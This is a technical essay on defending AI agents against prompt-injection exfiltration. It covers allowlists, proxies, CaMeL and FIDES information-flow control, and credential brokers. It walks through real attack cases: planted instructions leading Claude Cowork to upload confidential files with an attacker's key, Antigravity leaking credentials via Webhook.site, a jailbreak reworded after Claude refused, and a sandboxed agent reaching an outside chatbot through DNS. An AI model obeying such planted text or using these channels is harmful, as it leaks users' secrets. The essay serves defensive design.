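Johann Rehberger found the flaw before Cowork existed. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported it in the Claude chat app, which could run code under a default network setting called "Package managers only". The first domain on that setting's list of permitted domains was Anthropic's API, which can store files of up to 30 megabytes. The API saves each file to the account whose key is sent with the request. Rehberger's planted instructions led Claude to save an earlier conversation to a file and upload it with Rehberger's key. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, until Rehberger reworked the instructions.

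Anthropic's bug-reporting programme closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic said that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. The flaw was still there when Anthropic released Cowork.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user connects a folder of confidential real-estate documents and uploads a file from the internet that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyse them. The file contains hidden instructions to send the largest document to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. Cowork follows them without asking the user for approval. The attacker can then question Claude about the document, which contains financial figures and partial social security numbers. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. PromptArmor got a similar leak from the larger Opus 4.5 with a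 different hostile document, but gives no success rate for either attack.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially emphasised the user's responsibility to watch for suspicious actions, then said it would update Cowork's VM. Anthropic later described the fix as an additional proxy inside the VM. The proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the check in the VM because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

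Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning that an operator who permits a domain also permits everything an agent can do there. This lesson fits the case better than Anthropic's other one, which is to be wary of custom security software because its own proxy failed while the standard components did not. The proxy correctly enforced its list, and a well-tested proxy from another supplier would have let the files through if it had used the same list.

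Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the product after the repair, found that the new proxy decrypted only traffic to Anthropic's API. Cowork still checked traffic to GitHub, npm and the Python package registry PyPI by host name alone.

Cowork has since changed considerably. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that Cowork's sandbox has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July, although Enterprise customers have to turn this on. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a mandatory proxy outside the sandbox, which is safer than a check inside the VM because a program that gained full control of the VM might tamper with that check. The cloud sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, and Enterprise organisations have no network access by default.

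According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the list of permitted domains doesn't apply to web search, the tool for fetching pages, connected outside tools or Claude's Chrome extension. Changes to the list take effect only in new sessions, so an organisation that removes a dangerous domain also has to end the sessions already running.

### Permitting a host and permitting an account

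Cowork's list permitted a host without distinguishing between the accounts on it, and the stolen file went to one of those accounts. All the API's customers, including the attacker, use the same host name. An account may still be untrustworthy even if a reputable company runs the service.

The attacker also supplied the key, so keeping the operator's credentials out of the sandbox wouldn't have prevented the leak. An agent can also leak data with the operator's own credential. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub access token that software attaches only to requests for GitHub's API. An agent could still use it to publish private code as a gist, a page for sharing snippets. Checking the account wouldn't prevent this because the account is the operator's own. Either the token needs narrower permissions, or the proxy has to refuse requests that create gists.

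Anyone can create a Slack workspace or a Telegram bot, and an attacker's would use the same host names as a legitimate one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes allowlists in a healthcare deployment that let operations agents reach Slack's address for automated messages and Telegram's API. Its conclusion that an agent can't reach arbitrary addresses of this kind, whatever instructions it receives, overlooks these shared host names.

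Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, permitted a host where an attacker could collect data even more easily. In PromptArmor's November 2025 report *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user asks the agent to follow a guide found online. Hidden text in the guide leads the agent to gather credentials and code, put them in a web address, and open that address in its browser. A default setting blocked only the file-reading tool from opening the credentials file, so the agent read the file through the terminal.

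The browser had its own allowlist. Google's default version included Webhook.site, a public service that developers use for testing, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Anthropic had to make its API host safer because Cowork couldn't work without it, but Google could have left Webhook.site off the default list and let the developers who needed it add it.

PromptArmor also found three leaks in Antigravity that didn't require the browser tools, and a browser allowlist restricts only traffic that goes through the browser. PromptArmor published its findings without first reporting the flaws to Google, because Google's warning to new users already acknowledged the risk of data theft. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) described another leak, which used images displayed in the chat.

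### Repairs and their costs

Rehberger had suggested in October 2025 that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which is essentially what Anthropic later did. An operator that doesn't run the service needs the provider's help to impose such a limit. With Anthropic's tenant restrictions, an organisation's proxy adds a header to each request. The header lists the organisation's permitted accounts, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other account.

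According to Harmonic Security, the feature covers API keys, so it should have stopped PromptArmor's upload if the VM's traffic went through the organisation's proxy. It is available on Enterprise plans and to organisations that use Anthropic's developer console, but not on Team plans. The proxy must decrypt traffic to add the header, so it can read everything staff send to Claude, which makes it a valuable target itself.

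An operator can also restrict what the agent does on a host. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy that filters requests by host, path (the part of a web address after the host name) and HTTP method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data. Such rules can allow downloads from a registry and block uploads.

Limiting an agent to fetch requests doesn't always prevent leaks. Willison describes a leak in the email app Superhuman, which allowed images from docs.google.com. That host also serves Google Forms, and a form can store data sent in a fetch request.

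A limit on request size makes it harder to steal large files. If each request could carry 2,000 characters, a 30-megabyte text file would need 15,000 requests, which a monitor should detect. But a password would still fit in one request, and a tight limit would also block normal calls to a model's API, because each call contains the whole conversation.

When a permitted site redirects a program elsewhere, the program makes a new request, and the proxy should check that destination too. This check can block legitimate downloads, because many services keep their files on separate hosts. The ready-made rules in *Avalon-M1* therefore include the file servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

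The proxy can't check a request that the permitted server makes itself. Ghosh's example is the Go module proxy, a public service that fetches packages in the Go programming language from other sites. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported that researchers had made an approved server pass data from Vercel's sandbox to an unapproved one. The operator has to block the function that makes such requests or remove the server from the list.

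Even a refused connection can leak data if the sandbox looks up the destination's address first. A DNS lookup for an unfamiliar name normally reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, and the name can contain data. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter didn't cover.

Tracekit Box prevents this by giving the VM no network card. The host computer does the lookups, and looks up an unlisted name only after a person approves the connection. Cowork's proxy also handled lookups for the VM. The drawbacks are fairly small, though Pluto Security found that programs not designed to use a proxy fail. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* instead lets agents contact an internal DNS server, which could leave this channel open unless that server refuses to look up unlisted names.

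Some allowlist entries are so broad that adding rules can't make them safe. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns against wildcards such as `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers the storage of every Amazon cloud customer, including an attacker's. An operator who needs one storage location should list its exact name. PromptArmor also recommends asking whether an attacker could receive data at a domain by supplying a key or creating a form there.

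### A list for one coding agent

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent to maintain the furniture shop's website. The agent installs packages from npm and works on code in a private GitHub repository, and its harness calls a language model through the provider's API. The simplest list of permitted domains would include the domains of all three services.

| Entry | What it lets out | Best repair | Cost |
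|---|---|---|---|
| npm registry | Files published as a package under the attacker's account | Permit downloads only | The proxy must decrypt traffic, and the agent can't publish packages |
| GitHub | Code sent to another repository or posted on a public page | Permit only the shop's repository, with a token limited to it | The proxy must decrypt traffic, and code from other repositories needs extra rules |
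| Model API | Files and messages sent to the attacker's account | Remove it and have the harness call the model from outside the sandbox | Code running in the sandbox can't call the model |

Anyone with a free npm account can publish a package, so the registry can receive stolen files. The developer could avoid decrypting npm traffic by installing every package before the agent starts. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* supports this by applying one set of rules during setup and switching to another before the agent's first command. The agent then can't add packages during a task, which would be a nuisance in new projects but often acceptable in routine maintenance.

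GitHub needs rules on URL paths because Git, the program that transfers the code, uses POST, the HTTP method for submitting data, even when it only downloads. A rule that allowed only GET requests would block ordinary downloads of a repository. The shop's repository also has to stay private, because an attacker could read whatever the agent posted to a public one, just as a hostile website can read what a penetration-testing agent sends it.

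The model API is the easiest of the three to remove. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the VM so that Claude could still respond if the VM failed to start, so the agent can work without code in the sandbox having access to the model API. If a project does need the API, the proxy should allow only requests from the operator's account.

The developer should check the finished list for entries that other settings added. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Desktop, leaving product analytics on adds Anthropic's API to the agent's allowlist.

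### What a tight list costs

Allowlists can stop an agent from doing its job. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of security restrictions on 12 coding agents, each of which attempted 89 tasks three times. The strictest policy combined a list of 205 permitted domains with limits on files and administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited.

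The network list probably caused only a small part of the drop in success rates. Davidovich and colleagues also tested a policy that removed administrator rights but left network and file access open. The table shows two agents' success rates and the average cost of one pass through the tasks.

| Agent | No restrictions | No administrator rights | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9%, $13.28 | 56.6%, $14.25 | 53.9%, $15.41 |
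| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0%, $46.20 | 73.0%, $81.59 | 74.9%, $123.49 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points in total, 15.3 of them before the list was applied. Grok 4.5 did slightly better with all the restrictions than when it only lacked administrator rights, though a difference that small could be chance. The added restrictions raised Grok's costs by a further 51%, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that was due to the list. A list of 205 domains is also fairly permissive, so a three-host list might do more harm.

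Some of the extra failures may have happened because nobody told the agents about the policy, and they encountered it only as ordinary errors. Many of the extra failures were runs that continued until time ran out. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* gives a reason with each refusal, so programs fail at once instead of waiting. That might prevent some of the wasted effort, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test it.

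Research agents are harder to restrict because their operators can't predict which sites they will need. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for a research product, warns that a network limited to listed hosts will block some full-text papers, since free copies can be on almost any site. For an agent that only reads public pages, checking the whole address against a public index, as OpenAI does, is more practical than listing permitted hosts.

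Users can also get tired of a restrictive list and turn it off. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or accessing the network, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. After Anthropic added a sandbox that denied network access by default, requests fell by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. Strict limits can therefore reduce interruptions, as long as the work fits within them.

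When it doesn't, widening the limits is usually easy. Claude Code can ask the user to approve rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox, although administrators can disable this. Docker's *Policies* documents a single rule that permits all outbound traffic from its sandboxes. Common Paper, a contract-software company, tells ChatGPT and Codex users to turn on internet access for the agent and add the company's host to the allowlist. Each addition may be reasonable, but a list can grow this way until nobody remembers why some entries are there. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often users widen their lists or turn them off.

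Operators can make this less likely by starting with a list that suits the job. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes groups of hosts for particular programming languages, so a Python project doesn't need to permit the JavaScript registry. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* also has an audit mode that records what a policy would refuse without blocking it. An operator can run typical tasks in this mode and then add the hosts those tasks need. Someone has to review the log first, because it will also include any host the agent tried to contact because of instructions on a hostile page. These trial runs should use fake data and credentials, since audit mode wouldn't stop a leak.

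## Separating secrets from untrusted text: CaMeL and credential brokers

An allowlist can't stop a deceived agent from sending a password to a host on the list. Other designs keep secrets apart from the text that could deceive the agent, and don't depend on a model recognising an attack. Google DeepMind's CaMeL hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the agent's actions, and restricts where each piece of data can go. A credential broker keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's environment.

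### A planner that never reads the page

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide an assistant between two models. The planner takes the user's request and can call tools. The reader processes untrusted text, such as emails, and has no tools. The planner never receives the reader's output. It refers to the output by name, as in "show the user summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the text. Rahman and Kim found no leaks when they tested a split of this kind.

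An adversary who can't instruct the planner may still be able to corrupt its data. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But the reader extracts the address from the notes, and a line planted there can make it return the adversary's address instead. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and designed CaMeL to fix it.

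In CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and with the people or services allowed to read it. Under this scheme, called taint tracking, anything the program computes from a value inherits its labels, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted.

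Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. In Bob's case, the policy might allow the email if the user already trusts the recipient's address, and otherwise ask the user. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI.

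### The furniture shop's scanner under CaMeL

Suppose the security firm rebuilds its scanner on CaMeL. The firm asks the scanner to log in to the furniture shop's site with the test account and check the forum for pages that reveal other users' email addresses. The planner might write this program without seeing the site.

| Step | Label on the result | Check before the step |
|---|---|---|
| Get the test account's password | From the operator; only the login page may receive it | None |
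| Submit the password | Untrusted | The destination is the login page |
| Fetch the forum's first page | Untrusted | The address came from the operator |
| Ask the reader for the next page's address | Untrusted, because it comes from the forum page | None, because the reader has no tools |
| Fetch that address | Untrusted | The address is on the shop's site, and the request doesn't contain the password |
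| Send the findings | None | The recipient is the operator |

The intruder's text on the forum page now reaches only the reader, which has neither the password nor a way to send it. The text can still make the reader give a wrong answer, such as the address of the intruder's server instead of the next forum page. The interpreter blocks that request because the address isn't on the shop's site.

The password's label also protects against mistakes by the planner. If the program tried to put the password in a forum post, the interpreter would block it, because the label allows only the login page to receive the password. A label that named the whole site would allow the post, and the intruder could read the password there. CaMeL enforces whatever policies the operator writes, so careless policies give little protection. Willison worries about any system that makes users think about security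 policies, because he has found them hard to get right even after two decades in the field.

The reader can also mislead the scanner without breaking the policy. It might return a URL on the shop's site that logs the scanner out, or report that a page full of email addresses is harmless.

An operator can check the program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a model of every path it could take and tests rules against that model, such as a rule that no message may go to a recipient taken from untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, the planner has to repair the program before the target receives any requests. The method handles loops conservatively, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

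### What the labels miss

A program can reveal information through the path it takes as well as the data it sends. Suppose the program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a page contains a certain word. If the word isn't there, the value remains "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it now reveals that the word is absent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies, a problem Garby and colleagues had identified. CaMeL has a strict mode, intended to catch these dependencies, that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them.

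Refused calls can leak data too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof for a simplified agent that answers an email and has access to private notes. Without labels, the reader can copy the notes into the reply, which the agent then sends. When labels are added, the check blocks every reply, whatever the reader does, so the notes aren't sent but the email goes unanswered. An attacker who can see the contents of the refused requests may still learn about the notes, though seeing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless. An operator should therefore keep the details of refusals out of error messages and shared logs.

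CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. If an employee pasted in a hostile prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise with Claude Code, the planner would turn it into a program, and only a policy on the credentials could stop that program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust as one of CaMeL's main gaps and proposes screening the prompt first. Screening could help, but it would have the usual weaknesses of a filter.

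### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 routine tasks such as booking hotels and paying bills, gives some idea of how much this protection limits the tasks an agent can complete. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, tests CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, and it was only slightly more secure than SecureClaw.

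That may understate what CaMeL can do, because the researchers had to adapt it to their test. CaMeL's performance also depends heavily on setup. Its planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs it to perform reasonably well.

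*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels. Like an ordinary agent, its planner chooses one action at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a reader about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy may block its later actions.

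FIDES has two main policies. One allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. The other allows data to go only to people who may read all of its sources. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both can go only to:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The rule about readers doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

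The reader can also answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. If a user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested by email, the planner needs only a yes or no on whether there is a request. That answer carries at most one bit, so it can't contain a planted instruction, though an adversary could still make it wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

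| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The policies halved the ordinary agent's average, and FIDES recovered only some of the loss. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, twice its lead with GPT-4o.

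Without the policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With them, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks. However, they marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that FIDES can enforce correct labels. It doesn't show how well operators would choose labels, which they have to do without knowing where an attack will come from.

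Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that comparisons like this one are unfair to FIDES. An ordinary agent is safe only if a person approves its risky actions, so they count how often each agent needs approval. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their version, Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies, completed 59.1%.

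This is a good argument for operators who would otherwise require approvals, but many let their agents act without approval. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the person stops every harmful action. A real person might well miss some, given how readily Claude Code users approved requests, and that makes reducing the number of approvals more valuable.

### Newer models and teams of agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In one test, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and instructed a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

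The database contained a planted instruction. It never reached the first two planners, so their programs didn't change. But the coordinating agent included the text in its message to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. That planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The solution was to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that no planner receives the data.

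The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. Each figure is based on 949 attempts.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with data sent separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

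On a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Sending data separately reduced the share for those two models by less than one further point.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so on these figures CaMeL's drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits for that model. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and CaMeL is most useful against an adversary who keeps trying new ones, because its protection of the plan doesn't depend on an attack's wording.

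The researchers also tested CaMeL without its data policies, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. The tests therefore show that CaMeL protects the plan, but not that it would have caught a false address for Bob.

### When the next step depends on the target

A plan fixed in advance doesn't suit a penetration test. The scanner might find a login form, outdated software or an odd error message, and each calls for different tests. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, most of CaMeL's failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. Most steps in a penetration test depend on what the agent reads, whereas by Costa and colleagues' classification, only about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to choose its steps that way.

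The planner can prepare for different findings by writing a program with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program consisted of alternatives the agent didn't use. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance leading models achieved without the restriction.

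A target can also manipulate which branch of the program runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The planner had already included a step for closing cookie notices, so without any change to the program, the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site.

For the furniture shop, a planner could prepare branches for well-known flaws in forum software. A simple automated scan works in much the same way. But customers hire penetration testers partly to find flaws that nobody anticipated, and the planner can't write branches for those.

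FIDES is more flexible because its planner can open the page and then decide what to do. But opening the page makes the context untrusted, and most requests in a penetration test are consequential, so the operator would have to approve them one at a time or relax the policy.

Prudentia lets a person vouch for a text instead. A user can approve a ten-item to-do list once, and the agent can then carry out every item. This works for a colleague's email, but an operator can't sensibly vouch for a page written by a possible adversary. It may be more practical to let the scanner read the page and plan freely, but give it no access to valuable credentials.

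### How a credential broker works

With a broker, the agent writes a request with a placeholder where the key should be. The request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox. If the destination is approved for that key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. If instructions on a hostile page lead the agent to send its key elsewhere, the adversary receives only the placeholder. Password managers similarly check a login page's address before filling in a password.

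TRM Labs built a broker for its own agents on the assumption that the sandbox will eventually fail, which is sensible given what happened to CAI and ARTEX. With a broker, the CAI agent's environment variables would have contained a placeholder instead of the model's API key, and code running in ARTEX's shared container wouldn't have found a usable key either.

Several companies now offer brokers. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists examples from Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a dedicated proxy adds the credentials, and even the harness never receives them. Cloudflare adds them as traffic leaves the sandbox.

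How a broker inserts credentials affects how much protection it gives. Docker's *Credentials* describes two methods for its sandboxes. For a known service, the proxy writes the key into a specific header of each request to that service. For other services, it can replace a placeholder with the real credential anywhere the placeholder appears in traffic to a chosen domain. The scanner would need the second method because a login form usually sends the password in the request body.

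But replacing the placeholder anywhere creates a new risk. If the intruder persuaded the scanner to post the placeholder on the shop's forum, the proxy would apparently replace it with the real password, since the forum and the login page share a domain. This would publish the password even though the agent never had it. To prevent this, the broker has to limit each secret to a particular page and form field as well as a domain.

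OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, handles calls to language models more strictly. According to NVIDIA, its router removes any credential the sandbox supplies and adds the operator's own. This would also have defeated PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, because the stolen file would have gone to the operator's account instead of the attacker's.

OpenShell's protection for other credentials is less clear. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) states that the agent's code never receives the real keys, but it also states that the agent receives credentials as environment variables during setup. If those variables hold real keys, a command in the sandbox can leak them, as CAI's command did. An operator can check whether they do by using a fake key and listing the variables from inside the sandbox.

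### Keys that expire

Another kind of broker gives the agent a real key that expires soon and allows only a few actions. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a standard design in which one part of the broker decides whether the agent should have access and a separate part issues the key.

agentgateway (2026) objects that a temporary key is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory, and recommends adding keys at a proxy instead. Its own product is a proxy, but the objection is sound. The attacks on CAI took only seconds, so a key that lasts 15 minutes would still work when it reached the adversary, and software could use it immediately.

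Limiting what a key can do is often more useful than limiting how long it lasts. If the shop's test account can only read pages, a thief can't use it to delete users, however long the password works. A key for a code repository can be restricted to one project, and a key for a language model service can exclude expensive models. Temporary keys are also useful where a broker can't just replace a placeholder with the real key, as with some services that require the program to calculate a signature from the key.

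### A $600,000 key

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 31 August 2026 that in March an outsider stole a key within an agent's reach and used it for three weeks (METR, 2026). The outsider spent credits that would have cost about $600,000, although the company that supplied the model had given them to METR for free.

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server was meant to require a Google login, but the researcher had built the app controlling access with AI, and a flaw in the app silently turned the login off. METR suspects that an attacker found the server by searching lists of new websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its API key.

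The outsider had the same access to the agent as its user, so they didn't need to hide instructions in a page, and no target response was involved. CaMeL might not have helped, because it treats a request as trusted no matter who makes it. If a broker on a separate machine had held the credentials, the agent would have had only a placeholder to reveal.

However, the attacker also set up lasting access to the server. They could still have used that access to send requests through a broker, but shutting down the server would have ended the theft. A key that expired daily would have helped only if the attacker couldn't collect the next one. If the attacker spent the credits at a steady rate, each day of theft cost about $29,000.

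METR didn't notice sooner for several reasons. Its evaluations normally use large amounts of credit and produce many misleading errors. Not everyone could see on its usage dashboard which requests the provider had refused for exceeding the rate limit. And because the credits were free, METR got no bill that would have revealed the problem.

At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring for unusual use. Unlike a limit, which can stop the spending automatically, an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

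Spending limits can fail. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget was billed about $18,000 after an attacker found a forgotten public key and made 60,000 requests, taking the charges well past a $1,400 spending cap. Another customer said charges rose from $44,000 to $128,000 after they paused the service. A broker can add a second limit because every request passes through it, and it can refuse further requests after a set number.

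### What a broker leaves exposed

A broker can protect only the secrets the operator has stored in it. The agent can still read the rest of the session state, including its instructions, the operator's user name in a folder path, and the output of earlier commands. For a penetration tester, that output may be the most sensitive part. A broker couldn't have hidden the passwords AWS's agent copied into its findings, because nobody knew about them beforehand.

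Replies from a service can also contain new secrets. When the scanner logs in to the furniture shop, the site typically returns a session cookie, a string that identifies the logged-in user on later requests. Anyone who has the cookie can use the account until the session ends. If the broker hides the password but passes the cookie to the agent, a hostile page can include instructions to send the cookie. The broker therefore has to keep the cookie from the agent too, and add it to later requests itself.

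A broker also doesn't stop an adversary from misusing the access itself. It would have added valid credentials to the request that deleted a user in PortSwigger's lab, because the destination was approved. This makes the broker another confused deputy. The operator can reduce the damage by having the broker refuse actions such as deleting users.

Labels like CaMeL's can protect some data that a broker can't, because the interpreter tracks every value, including passwords found during the test. A security firm could use both designs. An agent without valuable credentials could explore the site freely, with a broker handling its logins. A separate agent could then write the report under CaMeL, since the steps are much the same for every customer, and the policy could allow the findings to go only to the firm.
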